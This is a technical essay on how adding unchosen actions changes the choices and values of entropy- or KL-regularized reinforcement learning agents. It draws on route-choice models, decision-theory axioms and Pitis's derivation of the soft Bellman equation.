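*A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (Knies, Lorca and Melo, 2021) adds a penalty of κ times the logarithm of the number of roads leading out of each junction on a route. The penalty is meant to correct a known flaw in the standard model. Suppose three routes are equally good, but two of them are identical until they split just before the destination. The standard model gives each route a third of the traffic, so the shared road gets two thirds of it merely because it forks near the end. As κ approaches 1, the shares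 approach a quarter for each of the overlapping routes and a half for the separate one. This is the clone problem again, and the uniform KL penalty solves it here because the near-copies split at a junction that the other route doesn't pass through.

With the penalty, closing a road can make some remaining routes less likely, whereas in the standard model it makes all of them more likely. Knies and colleagues describe a network with two junctions and three onward roads from each. With κ = 1, closing the middling road at one junction makes the routes through the other junction about 8% less likely. The closed road had less than an even share of its junction's traffic, so closing it makes that junction more attractive. For the same reason, under the condition in Proposition 3, a new road can make drivers worse off even when it causes no congestion.

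They also estimated κ from GPS records of 1,832 car trips in Borlänge, Sweden. The estimate was 0.20, or 0.62 when the model also included an existing correction for overlapping routes. Both estimates are clearly different from zero and lie between the values of κ for the entropy bonus and the uniform KL penalty. The larger estimate is doubtful because the model with both terms fitted the data worse than the model with the overlap correction alone. At its best fit, it should do at least as well, since the two models are identical when κ is zero, so the fitting procedure probably stopped too early. The penalty itself also corrects for overlap, so a positive κ might reflect routes that share roads rather than drivers who dislike having many options.

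## Do unchosen actions change which outcomes the agent pursues?

An added action can change what the agent does in earlier states, because the agent chooses where to go by comparing the values of the places it can reach. In the state where the action appears, it takes probability from the other actions but leaves the odds between them alone. To see why, divide one softmax probability by another, which cancels the sum Z:

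π(a)/π(b) = exp((Q(a) − Q(b))/α)

For a given α, the odds of choosing action a over action b depend only on their two Q-values, so independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) holds. If a's Q-value is 0.1 higher than b's and α = 1, the odds are exp(0.1), about 1.105, whatever other actions are available.

This again assumes that the Q-values stay fixed. Under an entropy bonus, adding even a very bad action can slightly shift the odds between the two actions if one of them leads back to the same state.

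### Two doors

Suppose the agent stands in front of two doors. Behind door A is a room with a single action worth 1.0, and behind door B is a room with a single action worth 0.9. Either action ends the episode, and opening a door earns nothing. With α = 1 and no discounting, the agent takes door A with probability

exp(1.0) / (exp(1.0) + exp(0.9)) = 0.525

Now a designer adds an action worth 0 behind door B, which makes the room there the same as the one in the earlier worked example. The room's soft value rises from 0.90 to 1.24, so the probability of opening door A falls to 0.440. Nothing behind door A has changed and the best action behind door B is still worth 0.9, but the agent is now more likely to open door B.

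The picture is different if we follow the agent all the way to the end:

| Path | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Door A, then 1.0 | 52.5% | 44.0% |
| Door B, then 0.9 | 47.5% | 39.8% |
| Door B, then 0 | – | 16.2% |

Both old paths have lost the same fraction of their probability, so the odds between them are still 1.105. The agent chooses door B more often only because it sometimes takes the new action there.

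### Why the odds between paths stay the same

The new action raises the room's soft value by ΔV, and the agent, once in the room, takes it with probability p. The old action's probability in the room is therefore multiplied by 1 − p, which equals exp(−ΔV/α) by the gain identity. The odds of choosing door B over door A are multiplied by exp(ΔV/α). These two factors cancel, so the odds of choosing door B and then the old action, relative to choosing door A, stay the same.

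The same cancellation works for paths of any length. Under the soft-optimal policy, the probability of an action is

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α)

If transitions are deterministic and there is no discounting, Q(s, a) is the reward for a plus the value of the next state. Multiply these probabilities along a path, and the value of every state after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is

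P(path) = exp((total reward − V(start))/α)

Every path has the same starting value, so the odds between two paths depend only on their total rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) reaches the same formula by treating the choice of actions as statistical inference, and points out that the path with the highest total reward is always the most probable. An agent in this setting behaves as if it made a single softmax choice among complete paths.

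However, several paths can lead to the same outcome, which makes the agent reach it more often. *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (Deleu, Nouri et al., 2024) gives the example of a program that builds molecules one fragment at a time. Two of the molecules can each be built by only one path, and a third by two paths, because the order of its fragments doesn't matter. If all three earn the same reward, each of the four paths has probability 25%, so the agent builds the third molecule half the time. Cloning the action worth 0.9 in the two-door example has the same effect. The odds between any two paths stay the same, but the odds of ending up with 1.0 instead of 0.9 fall from 1.105 to 0.553.

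Deleu and colleagues correct for this by lowering the reward of paths that share an outcome. If two equally weighted paths lead to the same outcome, the reward of each is reduced by α log 2, so that together they count as one path. No correction is needed if each outcome has only one path, as when a program writes a sequence in a fixed order.

By the same multiplication, the odds between two paths under a KL penalty are the reference policy's odds times exp(difference in reward/β). If the reference's weights on the old actions stay fixed, adding an action again leaves the path odds unchanged. But suppose β = 1 and the reference is uniform over the available actions. The new action then halves the reference probability of the path to reward 0.9, so the odds in favor of the path to reward 1.0 double, from 1.11 to 2.21. The choice of door also shifts in the opposite direction from the entropy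 case. The value of the room behind door B drops from 0.90 to 0.55, and the probability of choosing door A rises from 0.525 to 0.611.

The route model of Knies and colleagues covers the cases in between. Drivers' choices at each junction satisfy IIA for every value of κ, but the odds between whole routes satisfy it only at κ = 0. If a junction with one onward road gains a second, the odds of taking a route that avoids the junction rather than an old route through it grow by a factor of 2^κ. That is an increase of about 15% at κ = 0.20, their lower estimate.

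### What discounting does to the odds

With a discount factor γ below 1, the two changes no longer cancel. The old action's share in the room still falls by a factor of exp(−ΔV/α), because nothing separates it in time from the new one. The agent at the doors, however, sees only γΔV of the increase, so the odds of door B rise by just exp(γΔV/α). On balance, the odds of the path to 1.0 against the path to 0.9 are multiplied by

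exp((1 − γ)ΔV/α)

With γ = 0.5 and α = 1, the odds of the path to 1.0 against the path to 0.9 are exp(0.05), or 1.05, before the addition, because the agent at the doors also discounts the difference of 0.1 between the rewards. The new action has a ΔV of 0.34 and raises the odds to 1.25. Discounting thus shifts the odds toward the path to 1.0, even though the probability of door A falls from 0.512 to 0.470. The agent goes through door B more often than before, but the increase is too small to offset the visits on which it takes the new action.

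At γ = 0.99 the factor is only 1.003, but it grows with distance. If each room lies k steps beyond the choice of door, along corridors that offer no choices, the factor becomes exp((1 − γᵏ)ΔV/α). For k = 100 and γ = 0.99, that is 1.24. Fudenberg and Strzalecki show that a discounted choice between two outcomes approaches an even split as the outcomes become more distant. In that limit the added action no longer affects which door the agent opens, but the agent still chooses it 29% of the time in the room, so the factor approaches 1/0.71, or 1.41.

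Transport researchers usually work without discounting, but *A discounted recursive logit model for dynamic gridlock network analysis* (2017) adds a discount factor to the standard route model. The paper estimates it from taxi movements in the Tokyo area on two days in March 2011, including the day of the Great East Japan Earthquake. The estimated discount factor was lower for gridlocked networks than for ordinary ones. If the model is right, the odds between two routes depend more in gridlock on the side roads along the way, including ones that few drivers take.

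### What chance does to the odds

Random transitions also prevent the cancellation. The Q-value of an action now includes the average value of the states it might lead to, while the path goes through only one of them. Each random step therefore leaves a term behind in the formula:

(expected value of the next state − value of the state that came up)/α

The expected value covers states that the path never visits, so the menus in those states affect the path's probability.

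Suppose that door B leads with equal probability to one of two rooms, each with a single action worth 0.9. There is still no discounting, and α = 1. The path through door A to 1.0 is 2.21 times as likely as the path through door B and the first room. This ratio is twice the previous figure because door B leads to the first room only half the time. Adding an action worth 0 in the second room raises the value of door B by ΔV/2 and lowers the ratio to 1.86, although neither path passes through the second room.

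If the designer puts the new action in the first room instead, the odds rise to 2.62. The old action there loses 29% of its share, and door B again gains only half of ΔV, so the odds grow by a factor of 1.19, as they did with a discount factor of 0.5. The two cases match because, as Levine notes, discounting is equivalent to giving every action a probability of 1 − γ of ending the episode with no further reward. A discount factor of 0.5 then means that door B leads to its room only half the time.

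There is a way to keep the odds between paths independent of other menus even under chance. Weight each path by the probability of its random events times exp(total reward/α). Levine shows that no ordinary agent can produce this distribution, because it would have to influence the random events as well as its own actions. An agent that planned as if it could do so would value an action at

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + α log E[exp(V(s′)/α)]

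and would take terrible risks. With α = 1, a gamble with a 1% chance of 10 and a 99% chance of −10 would be worth 5.39 to it. The average payoff, which the usual soft Bellman equation uses, is −9.8. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) likewise treats this distribution as a target that may be out of reach. The soft-optimal policy produces the distribution over paths with the smallest KL divergence from the target, among those that a policy can achieve.

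Pitis lists as open questions whether IIA at each state implies IIA for whole paths, and what further conditions might be needed. The discounted two-door agent shows that some further condition is necessary. It follows the softmax policy and the soft Bellman equation, so it meets Pitis's axioms at each state, yet adding a third path changes the odds between two others. Deterministic transitions without discounting are sufficient. It is still unknown how far these conditions can be relaxed, and which conditions on preferences would also be sufficient.

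### Greedy execution

The odds above describe an agent that samples its actions. Suppose instead that a developer trains the agent with the entropy bonus and then runs it greedily. Before the second action is added behind door B, the Q-values of doors A and B are 1.0 and 0.9, so the agent opens door A and collects 1.0. Adding the action, which is worth 0, raises door B's Q-value to 1.24. The agent then opens door B and takes the action worth 0.9, so it collects 0.1 less because of an action it never takes.

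The agent's choices among complete paths violate Sen's condition α, because it picks the path to 0.9 from three paths but not from the two that remain when the worst is removed. Discounting doesn't change this, since it scales both doors' values equally.

The reversal arises because greedy execution chooses one step at a time. Door B is the more probable first step because two paths go through it. When the agent samples, the most probable complete path still goes through door A, at 44.0%. A developer who ran the agent along its most probable complete path would get 1.0 with or without the extra action.

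In general, the greedy agent switches doors when the gain in soft value exceeds the gap between the rooms' values. Using the gain identity, we can express that as a condition on how often the sampling agent would take the new action:

p > 1 − exp(−gap/α)

For a gap of 0.1 at temperature α = 1, the threshold is 9.5%, and any added action worth more than −1.35 behind door B exceeds it. For a gap as large as the temperature, the threshold is 63%. The greedy agent therefore gives up a large amount of reward only when the sampling agent would choose the added actions, taken together, most of the time. The thousand actions worth −5 each meet this condition. Behind door B, they raise the room's value to 2.22, so the greedy agent would pass up a single action worth 2.2 behind door A to collect 0.9. With one added action worth 0, the reversal disappears once α is below about 0.55.

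With a uniform KL reference that is renormalized over each menu, the designer would have to put the bad action behind the better door. At β = 1, adding an action worth 0 to the room behind door A lowers the room's value from 1.0 to 0.62, so the greedy agent goes through door B and collects 0.9.

*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a similar example with continuous actions, where the width of a range of actions replaces the number of actions. Half of the first state's actions lead to a good state and half to a bad one. In the good state, a tenth of the range gives a reward of 1 and the rest gives −20. In the bad state, every action gives −1. The best reward in the good state is higher by 2, but the bad state's range of equally good actions is ten times as wide, which adds log 10, or 2.30, to its relative soft value at α = 1. With γ = 0.99,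 the soft Q-values are −0.60 for going to the good state and −0.30 for going to the bad one. In the paper's experiment, a Soft Actor-Critic agent's policy at the first state settled around the actions that lead to the bad state. PPO, a common algorithm outside the maximum-entropy family, learned to go to the good one.

The example doesn't require carefully chosen numbers, since any reward between about −1.30 and 1 in the bad state would reverse the ranking. Zhang and colleagues also prove a general result. They insert an extra state after each option, where some actions lead onward and others lead to a dead end. By adjusting the dead ends, they can make the soft-optimal policy at a given state match any distribution, including a very bad one, without changing what a pure reward maximizer would do.

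Such a change in behavior can also be useful. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) study a grid world with a cliff, where a fence removes the actions that would lead over the edge. States beside the fence therefore have fewer available actions and a lower maximum entropy, and the greedy version of the soft-optimal policy, which they call its mode, avoids those states. At higher temperatures, it stays farther from the cliff and takes longer to reach its target. They regard the detour as protection against random errors in the agent's movements.

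The table below compares the settings for the two-door example, with temperature or KL strength 1. In the row with chance, the action worth 0 is added to the room that neither path visits. In all other rows, it is added to the only room behind door B.

| Setting | Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure reward maximizer | Reward collected | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Entropy bonus, sampling | Probability of door A | 0.525 | 0.440 |
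| Entropy bonus, sampling | Odds of path to 1.0 against path to 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| The same with γ = 0.5 | Same odds | 1.05 | 1.25 |
| The same with chance, no discounting | Same odds | 2.21 | 1.86 |
| KL penalty, uniform renormalized reference, sampling | Same odds | 1.11 | 2.21 |
| Entropy bonus, greedy execution | Reward collected | 1.0 | 0.9 |

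## Is this a departure from menu-independent preferences or from expected utility?

An agent with an entropy bonus opens door B more often once the room behind it gains an action worth 0, even though that action is worse than the one already there. Its preference between the two rooms therefore seems to depend on the menu of actions. The same behavior also fits menu-independent preferences if the agent ranks probability distributions over actions instead of single actions. Those preferences depart from expected utility, the standard theory of choice under risk. This second description is available for an entropy bonus but not for a KL penalty with a renormalized reference.

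### The deflationary argument

Take a single state with fixed Q-values again. The argument has three premises:

1. The agent ranks distributions over actions by one fixed function, F(π) = Σ π(a)Q(a) + αH(π).
2. Adding an action to the menu only enlarges the set of distributions the agent can pick.
3. An agent that picks the best member of every set by a fixed ranking satisfies Sen's condition α and best-element valuation.

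F depends only on the actions the agent takes with positive probability. An action with probability zero adds nothing to the expected reward, and nothing to the entropy, because p log p goes to zero as p does. A policy that splits 90–10 between two actions therefore has the same F whether the menu has two actions or two thousand.

A larger menu takes nothing away. With a and b available, the agent can pick any split between them. Once c joins the menu, it can also pick three-way splits, and the old splits are still there, as the ones that give c no probability. (If an old action leads back to the same state, its Q-value changes when c arrives, so F itself changes. The argument then has to compare whole policies. The discounted sum of rewards and entropy bonuses is a fixed function of the policy, and a policy that never takes c is worth exactly what it was worth before.)

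The last premise is true of any maximization. If the best member of a set also belongs to a subset, nothing in that subset is better.

The agent therefore chooses among distributions as consistently as a pure reward maximizer chooses among actions. Adding the action worth 0 raises the value of the room behind door B because it lets the agent choose a 71–29 split, which is worth more than the best distribution available before.

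The argument doesn't cover greedy execution. The greedy agent's path through door B has a lower value under F than the path through door A, so the agent isn't maximizing F and still violates condition α.

### Where expected utility fails

Under the independence axiom of expected-utility theory, replacing one part of a lottery with something equally good doesn't change how good the lottery is. Together with the other axioms, this implies that a lottery's value is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities.

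Suppose actions a and b are both worth 0 and α = 1, so the agent is indifferent between taking a and taking b for certain. If we mix each half and half with a, the first mixture is just a, worth 0, while the second is an even split between a and b, worth log 2, or about 0.69. Independence requires the two mixtures to be equally good, but their values under F differ. If we instead mix a and b with a third action c, both mixtures have the same entropy and the axiom holds. So the violation appears only when the options being mixed have an action in common.

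*Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney, 2026) states that nobody with expected-utility preferences strictly prefers a mixture of two lotteries to both of them. This follows from the axiom and is easier to see in behavior. The agent in the room does strictly prefer such a mixture, since it values the 71–29 split at 1.24 and the two parts at 0.9 and 0.

### Do people randomize on purpose?

Economists have used the same reasoning to explain why people give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Machina (1985), in *Stochastic choice functions generated from deterministic preferences over lotteries*, suggested that they may do so deliberately, because they prefer some mixture of the options to any single one. Machina's consistency condition is condition α applied to mixtures. If a person picks a mixture from a large menu, and that mixture is also available from a smaller menu inside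 it, the person must pick it from the smaller menu too.

Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues (2019) develop this idea into a full theory in *Deliberately Stochastic*. Their agent has a stable ranking of lotteries and picks the best mixture that each menu allows. They describe such an agent as fully rational, except that it may violate expected utility. The same is true of soft reinforcement learning, according to the deflationary argument.

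But the analogy is limited. The agent in this theory cares only about the final distribution of outcomes, not how it arises, so a clone adds no value. Under an entropy bonus, a clone can add as much as α log 2 to the state's value.

The two kinds of agent also choose differently. Removing an action that a softmax agent takes with probability p multiplies the probability of every other action by 1/(1 − p), so it never makes a remaining action less likely, a property economists call regularity. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that their agent must violate regularity somewhere, unless it randomizes only between equally good options. Suppose a person's favorite option is a certain mixture of lotteries A and B, and a third lottery, C, is slightly worse than that mixture. With all three available, the person mixes A and B and ignores C. If B is removed, the person switches almost entirely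 to C and rarely picks A. This happens because A and B are useful together as a hedge, whereas under an entropy bonus each action only takes probability away from the others.

Adeney tested whether people who mix prefer the mixture. About 900 online participants first divided weight between two lotteries, then between one of those lotteries and the mixture they had just made. Anyone who had made the mixture because it was the best option should have put all the weight on it the second time. Fewer than 15% of observations fit this pattern. About 75% fit noisy choice, in which a person leans toward the better lottery but doesn't always pick it.

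An entropy-bonus agent would fall in the larger group. Suppose it can either take an action worth 0.9 or accept a lottery that gives 0.9 with probability 71% and 0 otherwise. The soft Bellman equation gives a bonus for randomness in the agent's own choice of action but not for randomness in the environment, so the lottery is worth its average, 0.64. The agent would take the sure 0.9 about 56% of the time.

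A closer match to the entropy bonus is the perturbed utility model of Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*. Their chooser picks probabilities to maximize

Σ [ u(z)p(z) − c(p(z)) ]

where u(z) is the utility of option z and c is a fixed convex cost. Setting c(p) = αp log p gives F. The cost depends on the probability alone, and not on which option it belongs to or what else is on the menu.

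### The same behavior on different menus

An objective has real menu dependence if the value of a fixed behavior changes when only the options the agent doesn't take are changed. The table shows the value of always taking the action worth 0.9, with α = β = 1. The fixed reference in the last column gives equal probability to each of 1,001 actions, whether or not the designer currently allows them.

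| Actions available | Entropy bonus | KL, uniform renormalized reference | KL, fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −6.01 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.21 | −6.01 |
| 1,001 | 0.90 | −6.01 | −6.01 |

An entropy bonus passes. Taking an action for certain has no entropy, so it is worth the action's Q-value on any menu.

With a renormalized reference, the KL penalty for taking action a with certainty is −β log π_ref(a). This penalty grows when new actions take some of a's reference probability, even if the agent never chooses them. For example, a room with one action worth 0.9 is better than a room with one action worth 0.6. If the better room gains a second action worth 0, and the reference is uniform over both actions, its value drops to 0.55 (with β = 1) and it becomes the worse room. The agent can still do everything it could do there before, so no fixed ranking of behaviors can produce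 this reversal.

A fixed reference is compatible with menu-independent preferences because blocking or unblocking one action doesn't change the reference probability of another. The penalty on an action may be large, but it is the same on every menu. This holds only while the designer doesn't change the reference. Giving an entirely new action some reference probability means taking it from the existing actions, which increases their penalties.

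In Fudenberg and Strzalecki's model, where κ measures choice aversion, always taking one of n actions at a temperature of 1 is worth κ log n less than that action's Q-value, so its value is independent of the menu only when κ = 0. A test for menu independence must also cover randomized choices. If the temperature depended on the number of actions, always taking one action would still be worth its Q-value on every menu, but the value of an even split between two actions would change with the length of the menu.

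If adding an option lowers a state's value while the Q-values stay fixed and the agent maximizes its objective, the agent's preferences must depend on the menu. Under a fixed ranking, a larger set of possibilities can't be worse. An increase in value doesn't settle the question, because under a renormalized reference a sufficiently good new action raises the value even though it also increases the KL penalty on the old behaviors.

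As with κ, choices within a menu reveal none of this. In a 2014 version of their paper, Fudenberg and colleagues distinguish costs that may vary with the option from costs that may vary with the menu. A fixed reference that favors some actions makes the cost vary with the option. Renormalizing the reference makes the cost vary with the menu, but that variation cancels out of the choice probabilities.

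### Pitis on chance and choice

The deflationary argument takes the entropy bonus as given, whereas Pitis tries to derive it from axioms without giving up expected utility altogether. One reason to want both is that the usual justification for adding up rewards in a Markov decision process relies on the independence axiom, yet the soft Bellman equation violates that axiom wherever the agent chooses an action.

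Pitis argues that the axiom should apply to chance but not to choice. Averaging is appropriate when the environment selects the next state, because that outcome is imposed on the agent, whereas an agent that selects an action could have done something else. If a random policy and an imposed lottery lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities, Pitis holds that the agent should like the policy at least as much, because choosing for itself preserves its ability to deviate. The entropy bonus is then an "option premium", the extra value of choosing an action over having it imposed.

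The axioms concern base prospects. A base prospect is a starting state together with a deterministic plan, so all of its randomness comes from the environment.

- **Expected utility.** The usual axioms, including independence, hold for lotteries over base prospects.
- **Dynamic consistency.** Of two plans that begin with the same action, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected value afterward.
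- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** This has a policy part and a value part. Under Policy IIA, the odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their Q-values. Under Value IIA, the probability of an action depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it.
- **Monotonicity.** A better action gets a higher probability, and raising Q-values never lowers the value of the menu.

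Expected utility and dynamic consistency lead to the Bellman relation for deterministic plans, but they don't determine the value of a state where the agent will choose at random. Pitis uses that freedom to add the bonus, and also assumes that the Bellman relation still holds when the agent will choose at random in the next state.

The theorem covers agents with at least three actions and a discount factor below 1. Such an agent satisfies the IIA and monotonicity axioms if and only if, for some temperature α > 0, it follows the softmax policy, that policy maximizes expected Q-value plus the entropy bonus, and each state's value is the log-sum-exp.

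The proof begins with the policy. By Policy IIA, the odds of a over b are some function ψ of the gap between their Q-values. The odds of a over b, multiplied by the odds of b over c, must equal the odds of a over c, so

ψ(x)ψ(y) = ψ(x + y)

The only increasing functions that satisfy this are exponentials, so the odds are exp(gap/α), which gives the softmax policy. Luce used the same argument in 1959.

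The next step, which is new, finds the value of a menu. Value IIA and monotonicity together imply that removing an action costs an amount f(p) that depends only on the action's probability p. With two actions, we can start from either one and add the other:

V = Q(1) + f(p₂) = Q(2) + f(p₁)

By the softmax formula, Q(1) − Q(2) is α log(p₁/p₂), which gives one equation for f:

f(p) − f(1 − p) = α log( p/(1 − p) )

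With three actions, we can start from the first and add the others in either order. The result must be the same, and this gives another:

f( p₂/(1 − p₃) ) + f(p₃) = f( p₃/(1 − p₂) ) + f(p₂)

The function f(p) = −α log(1 − p) solves both equations. To show that no other function does, Pitis takes the difference h between f and this solution. It is continuous, with h(0) = 0 and h(p) = h(1 − p). If h had a positive maximum at some p, the three-action equation would give h the same value at p(1 − p). Repeating this step gives a sequence of points that approach zero, and h has the same positive value at all of them. This contradicts h being continuous with h(0) = 0, so h is never positive. By the same reasoning, it is never negative.

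This is the gain identity from earlier, derived here from the axioms instead of an assumed entropy bonus. In the room with actions worth 0.9 and 0, removing the worse action lowers the room's value by 0.34, and removing the better one lowers it by 1.24. Adding each loss to the value of the remaining action gives the same total, since 0.90 + 0.34 and 0 + 1.24 are both 1.24. Building up a longer menu one action at a time gives the log-sum-exp, and substituting that value into the Bellman relation gives the soft Bellman equation.

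The ordinary Bellman equation comes close to satisfying the same axioms. When there are no ties, a reward maximizer takes an action with probability one if removing it would lower the state's value and with probability zero otherwise, which fits Value IIA. The equation fails the axioms only because it gives two suboptimal actions the same probability, zero, even if one is worse than the other. Pitis concludes that choosing between the soft and the ordinary equation is "a design decision" about whether the agent values its own ability to choose.

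The axioms do rule out a softmax agent that values a menu by its average reward. Having more options can make that agent worse off. In the room, adding the action worth 0 would lower the value from 0.90 to 0.64. The agent also violates Value IIA, because removing one of n equally good actions doesn't change the menu's value, whatever n is, but the probability of that action is 1/n.

Pitis acknowledges that the theorem assumes choice is valuable and doesn't explain why it should be. The theorem also doesn't determine the temperature, and with only two actions, the axioms don't imply either the softmax policy or the value function. For continuous actions, a designer would also have to decide how to measure the size of a range of actions.

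Another problem is that policy IIA is unreasonable when some actions are near-duplicates. If a language model chooses among ten paraphrases of one answer and a single different answer, all equally good, the softmax policy gives the paraphrases a combined probability of 91%. Pitis suggests grouping similar actions and choosing between the groups first.

The theorem also doesn't cover a KL penalty. Pitis suggests a more general IIA axiom for that case, in which the odds also depend on the reference policy, but doesn't prove a corresponding result. Value IIA still separates the KL penalties the same way the same-behavior test does. With a fixed reference, removing an action always lowers the state's value by −β log(1 − p), so Value IIA holds. With a renormalized reference, the change in value also depends on the action's reference probability, so Value IIA fails. Pitis notes that it also fails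 for mellowmax.

### Does Value IIA assume the answer?

Once the policy gives every action a positive probability, Value IIA and monotonicity immediately imply that removing any action, however bad, lowers the menu's value. The functional equations only determine by how much. Someone who values a menu by its best element, and so thinks unwanted actions add nothing, therefore has no reason to accept Value IIA, and the theorem gives them no reason to change their mind.

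Pitis defends Value IIA on grounds of coherence. Removing an action with probability p multiplies the probability of every other action by 1/(1 − p), whichever action is removed. Two removals with the same effect on choice should therefore have the same effect on value.

It isn't obvious that Value IIA should hold. Suppose one state has three cloned actions, each with probability 1/3, and another has two actions, the worse of which has probability 1/3. At α = 1, the worse action is worth 0.69 less than the better one. Removing a clone doesn't change the agent's expected reward, but removing the worse action raises it by 0.23. Value IIA requires the state's value to fall by 0.41 in both cases. An agent that cared about reward and treated its own randomness as error would be indifferent to the first removal and welcome the second.

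Pitis calls Value IIA a strong assumption on which much of the result depends, and shows that, given the other axioms, it is equivalent to marginal consistency (the derivative rule from earlier) and to the perturbed utility form. The second equivalence connects the theorem to the deflationary argument, whose first premise is that the agent maximizes a fixed function of this form. The theorem adds that if an agent's choices satisfy Policy IIA and it values menus in this way, the bonus must be entropy.

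### Can any preference be made to look menu-independent?

The deflationary argument depends on counting the way the agent chooses as part of what it chooses. With no limit on this, we could treat "a, chosen from a menu of two" and "a, chosen from a menu of three" as different outcomes, and then nobody's preferences would ever depend on the menu. Fudenberg and colleagues make the same point about their model, whose additive form would fit any pattern of choices if the cost could depend on the option and the menu as well as the probability.

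With a single fixed cost, the form does have content, and they prove which choice data it can fit. The condition, called Acyclicity, extends the standard consistency test for deterministic choice. It implies that if x is more likely than y on one menu, x is more likely on every menu that contains both. It also implies that menus can be ranked by how strongly they compete with their members. Even data that meet both requirements can fail, as in one of their examples:

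| Menu | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y and z | 47.5% | 42.5% | 10% |
| y and z | – | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| x and z | 57.5% | – | 42.5% |
| x and y | 52.5% | 47.5% | – |

If a fixed cost could explain these figures, each probability would be an increasing function of a score, the sum of one number for the option and one for the menu. Option x is chosen from {x, z} more often than y is from {y, z}, so it must have the higher score. Equal probabilities must have equal scores, so y from the full menu must score the same as z from {x, z} (both 42.5%), and z from {y, z} the same as x from the full menu (both 47.5%). Adding up the three comparisons gives equal totals, because each side contains every option's number once and every menu's number once. But the first comparison is strict, so the totals would have to differ. No fixed utilities and cost can therefore produce the table.

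So the redescription is harmless as long as it includes only the probabilities of the actions the agent takes, not information about those it doesn't take. This restriction excludes some objectives that people might use, such as those with a renormalized reference.

Someone who cares only about outcomes can still object that probabilities over actions are too detailed. A certain payoff of 0.9 is worth 0.90 to the agent if one action leads to it, but 1.59 if two cloned actions do and the agent splits evenly between them. Both menus offer the same outcome, yet the agent prefers the second. The objector is right that menu independence, which holds for distributions over action labels, fails for distributions over outcomes. The labels belong in a description of the agent because the designer put them in the objective, but that doesn't mean they should matter.

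Rommeswinkel (2025), in *Procedural Mixture Sets*, works out what follows if they do count. Ordinary expected utility includes an assumption called reducibility, under which mixing something with itself changes nothing. Rommeswinkel drops it, so that deciding between a bus and an identical bus can differ from simply getting the bus. The other assumptions stay, including independence, and the order in which one builds up a complex choice from simple ones still doesn't matter. The value of mixing a and b with probabilities μ and 1 − μ must then take the form

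U = μU(a) + (1 − μ)U(b) + k[ −μ log μ − (1 − μ) log(1 − μ) ]

or a variant with Tsallis entropy and distorted probabilities, which one further axiom excludes. With k = α, this is the entropy bonus. Mixing an action evenly with itself adds α log 2, just as cloning the agent's only action does.

On this accounting, an entropy-bonus agent satisfies independence but violates reducibility. Rommeswinkel also shows that one can instead keep reducibility and apply independence only to mixtures of things with no options in common. The formula for those mixtures is the same. This restriction matches the earlier example, where independence failed when we mixed a with itself and held when we mixed it with c. Which axiom the agent violates therefore depends partly on which accounting we use, but it violates expected utility in either case.

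The constant k can also be negative. Rommeswinkel's main application is how long people take to decide, where "a ranks above b" means that a takes longer. In a made-up example, getting the only available option takes half a second, an even choice between two options takes 1.5 seconds, and an even choice among four takes 2.5. The choice between two identical buses takes as long as the choice between a bus and a plane. For someone in a hurry, the entropy of a choice would be a drawback. The axioms that produce the entropy formula don't determine whether choosing is good or bad. In Pitis's theorem, the monotonicity axiom makes it good.

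## What could make an unchosen action worth something?

Pitis's axioms make choice valuable but don't explain why it should be. Researchers have offered several reasons: the agent's tastes may change before it chooses, the reward function may be wrong, careful choice may take effort, and randomness may help training. All of these are consistent with softmax choices, but they imply different values for an extra action, and some don't apply to a machine with a fixed reward function.

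### Tastes that may change

In the random-payoff version of Fudenberg and Strzalecki's model, each action pays its Q-value plus an independent shock, which the agent sees before it chooses. The shocks follow an extreme-value curve called the Gumbel distribution. With scale α, a shock is at most x with probability exp(−exp(−x/α)). The best total is at most x only if every action's total is, so we multiply the probabilities:

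P(best total ≤ x) = Π exp(−exp(−(x − Q(a))/α)) = exp(−exp(−(x − V)/α))

The best total has the same distribution as a single shock, shifted up by V, the log-sum-exp. Its average is V plus about 0.58α, or just V if the shocks are centered on zero. The probability that an action has the best total is its softmax probability.

In the room with actions worth 0.9 and 0, at α = 1, the shocks make the second action the better one on 29% of visits. With centered shocks, the action the agent picks has an average base payoff of 0.64 and an average shock of 0.60. This average shock equals the entropy bonus from the earlier worked example. Under this reading, the bonus is the average shock the agent gets by picking whichever action is better on each visit.

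The economist Daniel McFadden built a theory of choice on this result in the 1970s, and John Rust extended it to problems with many steps in the 1980s. As Garg and colleagues restate it, if an agent follows the ordinary Bellman equation with the shocks included, an observer who can't see the shocks will think it follows the soft Bellman equation. This requires each shock to be added to the reward and to be independent of the shocks for all other states and actions. Only Gumbel shocks give the softmax rule. Matějka and McKay remark in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* that nobody has a clear economic or psychological reason to expect that distribution.

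Kreps's theorem describes a more general preference for flexibility. A person values a menu as if unsure which of several states of mind they will be in later, and adds up the value of the best item in each state. A bad option adds something only if it is the best one in some state, and a clone of another option adds nothing because it never beats the original. Gumbel shocks have no upper limit, so even an action worth −5 is sometimes the best one. They also make clones valuable, because each action label gets its own shock. If the shocks belonged to outcomes instead, two identical actions would share one shock and the clone would add nothing.

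Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019), in *Dynamic Random Utility*, add an axiom for people who correctly predict their own behavior. If one menu contains another, such a person strictly prefers the larger menu exactly when they will sometimes choose one of the extra options, so an option they have no chance of choosing adds no value. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for flexibility and random choice*, had studied the same match between menu preferences and later choices, as well as the case of a person who overlooks some future state of mind.

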